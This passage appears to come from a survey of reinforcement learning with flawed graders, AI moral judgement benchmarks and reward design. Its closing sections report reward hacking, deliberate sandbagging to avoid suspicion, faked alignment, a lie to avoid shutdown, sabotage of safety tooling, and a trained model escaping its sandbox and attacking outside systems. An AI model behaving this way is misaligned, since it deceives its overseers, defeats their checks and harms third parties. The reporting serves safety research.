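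"Spurious Rewards" attributes the improvement from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%, but a token at 90% can reach 100% without hitting the limit. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones. On this account, random rewards strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well for it.

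A second group thinks the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to provide such a signal, and reports that random rewards also improved some models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the difference to how strong each model was to begin with.

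The groups used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so nobody has settled the question. The evidence of memorisation seems to me the hardest to explain away, though it doesn't account for gains in other model families. The explanations are compatible, since random rewards could bring out either a useful habit or a remembered answer.

The dispute affects how far to trust the other results in this section. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. If such a model can improve on a familiar benchmark with meaningless rewards, a good score there after training with a noisy grader is weak evidence that noise is harmless. Lv's experiment is less open to this objection than most, because its policy failed to learn when the rewards for half the questions were flipped. Meaningless rewards alone therefore can't explain why it learned when 40%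 were flipped.

### Better graders and hardened judges

A more accurate grader helps, up to a point. Gupta and Joshi report that in one set of experiments, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, extra accuracy helps less. One learned verifier was far better at classifying answers than the usual rule-based checker, but training with it raised the policy's results by only 0.8 points.

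Small repairs to an existing grader can work as well as a new grader that needs more resources. One system keeps its rule-based checker and has a small model recheck only the answers the rules reject. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The recheck fixes false negatives (right answers that the rules reject), but the system's developers didn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepts. Another team removed about half of the undeserved rewards in a set of unit-test suites by repairing the 18 worst suites.

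Developers can also harden a judge by training it on the answers that fooled it. In the most thorough test, this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But when the researchers searched again for text that would fool the hardened judge, they found some that made it accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. Training a policy for long enough amounts to the same kind of search, so hardening may only delay the problem.

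Neither remedy helps if the written criteria are flawed. The study of medical rubrics in the last section found that a stronger judge applies a bad rubric more faithfully.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, some algebra can undo the errors on average. With a false positive rate of $f$, an answer's expected reward is $f$ if it is wrong and $f + J$ if it is right. The corrected reward

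$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

therefore averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. With a false positive rate of 10% and a $J$ of 0.7, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14.

Calculating the advantages would cancel this correction, so the researchers apply it afterward. Dividing by $J$ also magnifies random variation from sampling, by a factor of ten when $J$ is 0.1.

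A simpler version requires only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. In an experiment with a checker that rejected answers in a certain format, this version raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

All such corrections assume that the grader's error rates stay the same whatever the policy writes. One correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical errors, even though the researchers had given it the true error rates. Nobody has tested these corrections on grader mistakes that a policy can learn to cause. I doubt they would work there, because the false positive rate can rise from nearly zero to nearly 100% within a single run.

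### Occasional trusted checks

Some questions have a reliable grader that is too slow or expensive to use every time, such as a panel of experts. Egashira and colleagues tried using the perfect grader on some training steps and the flawed one on the rest. For flaws that had only stalled learning, using the perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to restart it. For the "python" flaw, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two.

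The policy usually kept using the trigger keyword, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which passed both graders. The flawed grader then accepted every answer, so training steps that used it gave no learning signal, and all the learning came from the steps that used the trusted grader. This outcome is good for arithmetic but would be less welcome if the trigger were something people dislike, such as flattery.

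When trusted checks are scarce, it helps to choose carefully which problems get them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy graded itself by majority vote, a method that tends to end in collapse. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers picked those problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random.

### Updating the grader along with the policy

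The last remedy is to keep updating the grader as the policy changes, as Alibaba's Qwen team did with its monitor for cheating and DeepSeek did with its proof verifier. A fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on.

Updating the grader with new labels doesn't help much if those labels come from the policy itself. In one experiment, the reward was a model's confidence in the policy's answers. When that model was a frozen copy of the policy, the policy had learned to exploit it by about step 100. When it was the policy itself, updated at every step, this didn't happen in the experiment's 150 steps, but in longer runs by other researchers that kind of reward collapsed too.

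## Can models judge what is ethically right?

In the experiments on training against flawed graders, researchers could measure the damage because they had the right answers. Ethics has no set of answers that everyone accepts. Researchers can still test whether a model predicts what people would call wrong, and models do this fairly well in clear cases. Models can also list most of the considerations that philosophers think matter in a dilemma. But an irrelevant story can change a small model's moral judgement, and many models abandon a moral answer when told that experts disagree. Companies train ethical judgement anyway, mainly by having models grade answers against principles the companies wrote.

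### What a test could measure

Suppose a model advises a woman who is deciding whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. A researcher could compare the model's advice with what most people would advise. This is easy, but the result depends on which people the researcher asks. The researcher could also compare it with the advice of professional ethicists, who have thought about such cases for longer, but they disagree too.

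We can test whether a model's ethical advice is consistent without having a standard for what is right. If someone asks whether to move their father into a care home, the advice shouldn't change because the father is called George instead of Henry. But a model that recommends the care home to everyone would also pass this test, even if that is the wrong advice for some families.

Graders could also score the model's reasons instead of its verdict. They could check whether it noticed the father's wish, the stairs, and the daughter's own health. Two good answers could then reach opposite conclusions, though somebody still has to decide which reasons count. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that researchers rely too heavily on whether a model's verdicts match people's.

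### What people call wrong and what is wrong

In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. A model trained to predict American opinion in 1958 would have called these marriages wrong, and it would have been correct about what Americans thought. Whether the marriages were actually wrong is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about what kind of question it is.

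Moral realists think a moral claim can be true whatever anyone believes, so the majority in 1958 was mistaken. On this view, survey answers are evidence about what is right, but they can be systematically biased. A realist developer would hope that a model could learn to be more accurate than its labels, as in weak-to-strong training, but would have no answer key to check whether it had.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think. Some of them hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude and doesn't describe anything. It doesn't follow that the majority is right. An anti-realist can still object that a majority view rests on false beliefs, or that its holders wouldn't accept the same treatment themselves. Opinion surveys come closest to settling moral questions for relativists, who think "right" means right by a society's standards, but a developer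 would still have to choose which society's standards to use.

Pluralists think that several values matter and that reasonable people can weigh them differently. Snoswell and colleagues take this to rule out a definitive moral ground truth. Some answers are still unacceptable, however. Advice to lock the father in his bedroom so that he can't fall would be bad under any reasonable weighting of his wishes and his safety. A test can therefore mark a model's answer wrong if it falls outside the reasonable range, even if the test can't rank the answers within that range.

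### ETHICS and Delphi

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. A typical commonsense item describes something a person did, and the model has to judge whether it was clearly wrong. The labels come mostly from crowd workers, and the researchers dropped items on which the workers disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model knows widely shared norms, but it is little evidence of how well the model judges cases that divide people.

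*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained on a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations. Delphi learned to respond to some fine distinctions. For example, it called killing a bear wrong but accepted killing a bear to save your child. After the researchers put it online for anyone to question, users found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could get it to approve of atrocities.

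Talat and colleagues argued in a reply that the project confused description with prescription. Delphi had learned what certain crowd workers thought, but it answered "It's wrong" without saying whose opinion this was. The developers called Delphi a research prototype and warned people not to use it for advice. This is a better defense against the charge of recklessness than against the charge of confusing description with prescription. In 2022 Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality and found that, with some inconsistencies, it tended to reflect the moral principles of the demographic groups that had labeled its training data.

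### Do larger models agree with people more?

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. It has collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave the same kind of dilemma to 75 model configurations with 270 million to 1 trillion parameters. Some configurations differed only in whether extended reasoning was switched on.

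The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, social status and fitness, how many there are, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor $k$, Takemoto calculated how much changing that factor alone changes the chance that the model spares somebody. Calling this $m_k$ for the model and $h_k$ for the human players, the distance between them is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

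This distance shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the players, and one a thousand times as large was about twice as close. Size explained half of the variation between models. Models with extended reasoning were also closer, especially the small ones. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, so the exponent is somewhat uncertain.

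It's less clear that matching the players' choices more closely makes a model better. The players in the original experiment tended to spare people of higher social status, and a model gets a better score for sharing this preference. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex, so a model can't agree with both the players and the commission.

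Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend on a different test. The test was based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis had 21 models rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis then compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

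Models and people ranked the scenes roughly the same way. But the models were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. Almost every company's larger and newer models were further from the American average. Kirgis read this trend off a chart that compresses the ratings into two dimensions, and he calls the results preliminary.

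The two findings can both be true, because agreement with people seems to involve several different things, only some of which increase with model size. The car dilemmas barely touch on loyalty or sanctity, and their players were volunteers from around the world, not a national sample of Americans. A larger model could agree more with those players about saving the greater number while giving less weight than the average American to loyalty to an employer. Kirgis suggests that training for honesty might reduce the weight a model gives to loyalty, since the two often conflict, but his study couldn't test this.

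A model's ratings may also be a poor guide to its advice. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a standard moral foundations questionnaire, then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. The questionnaire scores didn't match the values the advice supported. Many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

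### Do irrelevant details change the verdict?

People's moral judgements may depend on things that have nothing to do with morality. In some psychology experiments, people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models for the same weakness by putting a short, unrelated story before a moral question. The story might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell.

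One set of questions offered two actions, one of which followed a common moral rule and one of which broke it. If $p_f$ and $p_v$ are the probabilities that the model gives to following and violating the rule, the measure is

$$\frac{p_f}{p_f + p_v}$$

In the easy cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, this measure should be close to 1. Unpleasant stories lowered it by more than 30 points on average for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. That is the study's most quoted figure, but pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's score. Across all the models, unpleasant stories lowered the measure by at most a little over 10 points compared with neutral ones. Much of the Llama model's drop therefore probably came from adding text to the prompt, whatever its mood.

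The models also judged other people more harshly after an unpleasant story. Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" about everyday acts rose by more than 20 points. But GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the four models, showed no significant effect on either set of questions about other people's behaviour, so the result might apply mainly to small models.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote 1,000 moral cases and added Shaw's stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. They had the models list the morally relevant features of each case, then used a separate model to turn the lists into vectors and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. Lists for the plain and cluttered versions of a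 case had average similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The models often listed a different number of features for the cluttered version, but the content stayed much the same.

This doesn't refute Shaw and colleagues, because a model can list the same features and still reach a different verdict. The average can also stay high when the one feature that matters is missing. Suppose nine features of a case each have a close match in the second list, at 0.87, but the tenth, that the patient never gave consent, is missing, so its best match is only 0.60. The model has misunderstood the case, but the average is still 0.84, well within the range the researchers found.

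### Pressure towards a right or wrong verdict

Changing an answer under pressure isn't always bad, since the person applying the pressure may be right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore pushed nine models in both directions. They added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without giving any reason. The factual questions came from two standard tests, and the 2,000 moral questions came from ETHICS. With the strongest wording, the averages were:

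| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Average ratio of corrected to abandoned | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell good pressure from bad on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones. On moral questions, reasoning first made the models give in more often to both kinds of pressure, about 51% of the time for each. Telling them to judge independently cut both rates to about 17%.

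The first row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. With two options, guessing gives 50%, so the models' moral answers had almost no relation to the labels. If the answers were in effect split at random into "right" and "wrong", pressure should overturn about the same share of each, and the ratio would be close to 1 whether or not models can recognise good moral advice. GPT-4o's score of only 48.6% is also odd for a dataset built from clear cases, and may mean that something went wrong when the researchers converted the questions into a choice between A and B.

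The factual result is also less solid than the average ratio of 1.58 suggests. A few models with very high ratios pull up that average, and dividing the average rates instead gives 1.26. Two Qwen models followed misleading pressure more often than helpful pressure.

One of the study's findings holds despite these objections. Even when models gave more than 90% probability to a moral answer that matched the label, misleading pressure overturned it 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.3% for factual answers. An unsupported claim about what experts or most people think was enough. A person who asks for moral advice and then pushes back may therefore change the model's answer without offering an argument.

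### Acceptable verdicts and good reasons

Suppose a mother asks two models whether to read her teenage daughter's diary, and both advise against it. One has learned that people usually call reading diaries wrong. The other takes account of the daughter's privacy and of what would happen to her trust in her mother. The mother can't tell the models apart by this advice, but she might if she adds that her daughter has talked about killing herself, because that fact should change how much privacy counts. An irrelevant detail, such as the diary being green, shouldn't change the advice.

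A model that responds to moral reasons has to change its judgment when a morally relevant change warrants it, and keep its judgment when only irrelevant details change. The distractor studies test only the second ability. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

Philosophers distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce acceptable answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits the distinction to Haas and colleagues, whose 2026 paper in *Nature* warned of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two more difficulties from that paper. Moral judgement depends on many interacting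 considerations, some of which are not moral, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without holding any of them.

Competence matters in practice because no test can cover every situation, and a model that has only learned verdicts might fail in a case unlike those it has seen. According to UAB, the university of one of the *Nature* paper's authors, the authors argue that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, for example before anyone relies on a model to allocate organ transplants. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it, however well they reason.

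Some researchers therefore grade the reasoning in parts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) graded five in *Discerning What Matters*: finding the morally relevant features, weighting them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising what information is missing. The last is easy to overlook, but a good adviser would ask whether the father with dementia can still understand the risk of living alone before discussing a care home.

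### Are the models bad at this, or the rubrics?

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a set of 1,000 dilemmas meant to test moral reasoning rather than outcomes. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, and a judge model checks each answer against every criterion. The best models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison is unfair. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write one coherent answer. Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, then had the same judge check how much of each philosopher's rubric the model's version covered:

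| Model | Coverage by its rubric | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The models can evidently produce many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either small models are nearly as good as large ones at finding moral considerations, or the judge accepts generic points too readily. Scoring a model's rubric for one dilemma against the philosopher's rubric for a different one would help to separate these explanations.

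Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics, more than twice the 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Most of the difference came from practical advice and framing, such as presenting both sides evenly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. But the philosophers had slightly more considerations of their own about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878).

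In the last part of the study, GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public rubrics and rewrote those that were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions allow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were clearly too demanding, for instance because they combined several requirements, but making a criterion more general nearly always makes it easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new rubrics hardly distinguish a tiny model from a leading one.

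The study gives good reason to doubt that models miss a third of what matters in a dilemma. It doesn't show that they weigh the considerations they find well, and Zhu and Lazar say their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from those behind it. Nobody asked the philosophers to write ordinary answers, so we don't know whether 70% is a poor score for a person.

### Turning written principles into a reward

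A developer who wants to train ethical judgement needs a score for each answer, and hiring people to compare thousands of harmful answers is slow and unpleasant for them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an alternative in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a list of principles, and a model applies them. The method has two stages, one of rewriting and one of reinforcement learning:

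1. Give a harmful request to a model that has learned only to be helpful. A man might ask how to read his wife's messages without her knowing, and the model explains how.
2. Show the model its answer with one of the principles, and have it criticise the answer. It might write that the answer helps him to spy on somebody.
3. Have the model revise the answer to fix the problem, then repeat the process with other principles. The final version might decline and suggest that he talk to her about what is worrying him.
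4. Train a model on the revised answers.
5. Have the new model write two answers to each of many requests, and ask a model which one fits a principle better.
6. Train a reward model on these choices, together with people's choices about which answers are more helpful, and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In the fifth step, the model's probability can serve as the label. Suppose it gives 80% to answer $a$ and 20% to answer $b$. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

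$$-\,0.8\,\log\sigma(r_a - r_b)\;-\;0.2\,\log\sigma(r_b - r_a)$$

which is smallest when $a$ scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher than $b$.

People choose the principles, but the model interprets them in each case. A principle that says to prefer the less harmful answer is useful only if the model can already recognise harm, which it learned to do mostly from text. Any weakness in its moral judgement therefore affects the labels. If an irrelevant story in a request makes the model judge more harshly, the reward model trained on those labels will learn to do so too. Like any judge with a rubric, the labelling model also can't penalise a fault that neither the principles nor its training leads it to notice.

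OpenAI's rule-based rewards leave less to the model's interpretation. Mu and colleagues introduced them in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Developers break the behaviour they want into small statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgemental about the user". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer, and training adds the weighted total to the ordinary reward:

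$$R = r_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The developers fit the weights $w_i$ on a small set of answers whose correct order they already know. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a reply to the man who wants to spy on his wife at 2 if it complies and 0.5 if it refuses. The rules subtract 3 for helping him spy, add 1 for a brief apology and subtract 1 for a lecture. Complying then scores −1, refusing with a brief apology scores 1.5, and adding a lecture to that refusal lowers its score to 0.5. If a model lectures too much, developers can correct it by changing one weight, without collecting new comparisons. But they still have to settle most of the ethical question themselves, by deciding beforehand which requests the model should refuse.

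### The principles companies use

Anthropic's first constitution was a list of short principles. The one it published in January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains its reasons, because Anthropic thinks a model that understands them will do better in unforeseen cases. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. When being safe, which includes not undermining human oversight, conflicts with being ethical, the document generally puts safety first. Anthropic explains that training might give a model bad values without the model or anyone else noticing.

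The document also mostly leaves open whether there is a moral ground truth. It asks Claude to treat ethics as a subject of inquiry, to take moral intuitions seriously as evidence even when no theory explains them, and to divide its confidence among competing views. This approach suits a moral realist, who would expect the inquiry to find moral truths, but it doesn't require an anti-realist to share that expectation.

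OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around a ranking of instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Many of the Spec's other provisions are defaults that developers or users can change. By default, the model is meant to be objective on contested questions and set out the main positions fairly. OpenAI trained some of its reasoning models with a method it calls deliberative alignment. The models learned the text of its safety policies and reasoned about it before answering, and a judge that could see the relevant policy scored the results.

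Two models trained on these documents might both give the daughter good advice about her father. The first might be more willing to say what it thinks she should do, while the second might be more likely to lay out the options. In either case, the training can measure only whether an answer fits the document.

### Values that a reward model starts with

Besides the written principles and the raters' choices, some of a reward model's values come from the language model it is built on, before it sees any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score words that psychologists had sorted by the values they express. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words related to agency, such as independence and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words related to communion,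 such as love and friendship.

The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same data in the same way, and they traced it to the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words. Malik and colleagues had similarly found that reward models inherit mathematical ability. A developer who picks a starting model because it is good at maths may therefore be unknowingly choosing some of the reward model's values. Scores for single words don't show how large the effect is on long answers, for which the preference data provides much more guidance.

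### What averaging does to minority views

When raters disagree about an ethical question, training usually combines their choices into scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that these scores ignore how much each rater cares. Reinforcement learning then makes the model favor the majority's answer by a much larger margin than the raters did.

Suppose 70% of raters think the daughter should respect her father's wish to stay at home, and 30% think she should put his safety first. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If nothing held the policy back, it would give the higher-scoring advice every time, and the 30% would never see their view. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$, at a strength $\beta$, the best policy is

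$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If the original model gave the two kinds of advice equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the policy gives them 70% and 30% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, the odds become (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the advice that 30% of raters preferred. Deciding each label by majority vote beforehand makes this worse, because with three randomly drawn raters per comparison, a view held by 30% of people wins the vote in only 22% of comparisons.

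Giving each view in proportion to its support wouldn't help much, because the daughter would get one piece of advice or the other by chance. An answer that explained both considerations and asked how well her father understands the danger might satisfy most of both groups. Raters can reward such an answer only if it is among those they compare, so developers have to make sure the policy sometimes writes one.

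Raters in the minority are sometimes right, rather than just different in their tastes. In 1958, 94% of Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people and 4% approved. A reward model trained on ratings from a cross-section of Americans that year would have scored condemning these marriages about 3 points higher than approving of them. A model trained to maximize that score would have condemned them practically every time.

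## Do models act on what they judge to be right?

A model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. Models have cheated on programming tasks after researchers told them not to, and some have written in their reasoning that they were about to cheat. Training on tasks that reward cheating makes this worse. In some experiments it has also led to deception and sabotage, though attempts to reproduce that result have had mixed success. A good score on a moral test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when cheating is rewarded.

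### Asking a model not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published results from a task on which a model usually cheated. It had added different instructions to see whether any of them helped. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts in which the model cheated |
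|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating, and the differences between them may mean little. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so METR may have tried each instruction only about 20 times. In that case, 70% and 80% differ by two attempts.

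An instruction like this could fail because the model doesn't regard its trick as cheating. In a benchmark by Thaman that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification, which suggests that models often present an exploit as a legitimate solution. If a model doesn't recognise that it is cheating, its judgement is poor, and better training in recognising cheating might fix that.

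Other cases are harder to explain this way. Rogero reports that models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they were told not to cheat, then cheat anyway. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the right answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It had little reason to hide this unless it expected people to object.

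### When cheating spreads

The experiments with flawed graders showed that training reinforces whatever the grader wrongly accepts. A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks might learn only a few coding tricks, or it might also start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has this broader effect.

In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and to pretend that it accepted its safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study,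 it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

When somebody asked this model about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then made up what it called a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people. After ordinary training on human preferences, the model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned on programming tasks.

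Anthropic researchers ran another experiment in 2026 on a model the size of the company's large Opus models. They trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were hackable. They call the result Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might produce if the company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

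In simulated hacking exercises where it could earn a score, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and that no outside target was permitted. It described the outside systems as real, then attacked them anyway. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

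In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. The Anthropic researchers built a simulation with the same target. In it, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site seemed real, then attacked it to get the answers despite the ethical objection in the notes.

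When there was no clear grader, or no reward for misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought rewards beyond the current task. The 2025 model, by contrast, sabotaged safety research and lied about its goals in conversation.

The two models were trained differently. MacDiarmid's team first trained a pretrained model on documents that described the tricks, which might have taught it to see reward hacking as part of a generally bad character. Hacker-Opus went through large-scale training in many environments, which might instead have taught it to do almost anything for a high score during a task. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

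Hacker-Opus behaves well elsewhere, so the problem is easy to miss. A developer who tested it only with questions about its values and goals would probably have approved it. Anthropic had similar trouble with models it really used. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving those models, Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

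### Attempts to reproduce the result

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the 2025 result with open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They report some misalignment, but it was inconsistent between models and training runs even though the models reliably learned to cheat. They had also implanted knowledge of the tricks beforehand, so implanting it evidently isn't enough to produce broad misalignment every time.

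In July 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* described training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied hackable coding tasks without hints, so the models had to discover the tricks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. After training, both models also cheated more on new tasks, including a chess game against a strong opponent.

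But they hardly misbehaved in any other way. Both models scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from the 2025 experiment, which include sabotage and cooperation with criminals. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes interfered with monitoring, which it had also done before the training.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of useful tricks without acquiring a general drive for reward. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first exploit that came to mind and gave up if it didn't work. Such a drive should have made them search harder. The researchers also note that their training may have been too weak, and that nearly all their tasks involved software. They doubt that the two models are immune to broad misalignment, because both developed it when trained directly on examples of insecure code.

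Yudelson and Ivanov saw essentially no undesired behaviour in tests without a clear or guessable reward, and Hacker-Opus also appeared aligned in such tests. When there was a reward to win, Hacker-Opus carried out long attacks, while the smaller models mostly took easy shortcuts. That difference could come from the training, or more capable models could be better at pursuing a reward once they have learned to seek it.

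### The grader's wishes against the user's

OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader internally and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise. If a customer wants correct code and the grader rewards correct code, a model trying to satisfy the grader will write the same program as one trying to satisfy the customer.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

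They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at improving its abilities:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
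| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions. It broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted a finished task, and kept it when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents in that condition said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Before reading any documents, it had broken the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. So it could keep a promise, but mostly did so only when it expected a reward.

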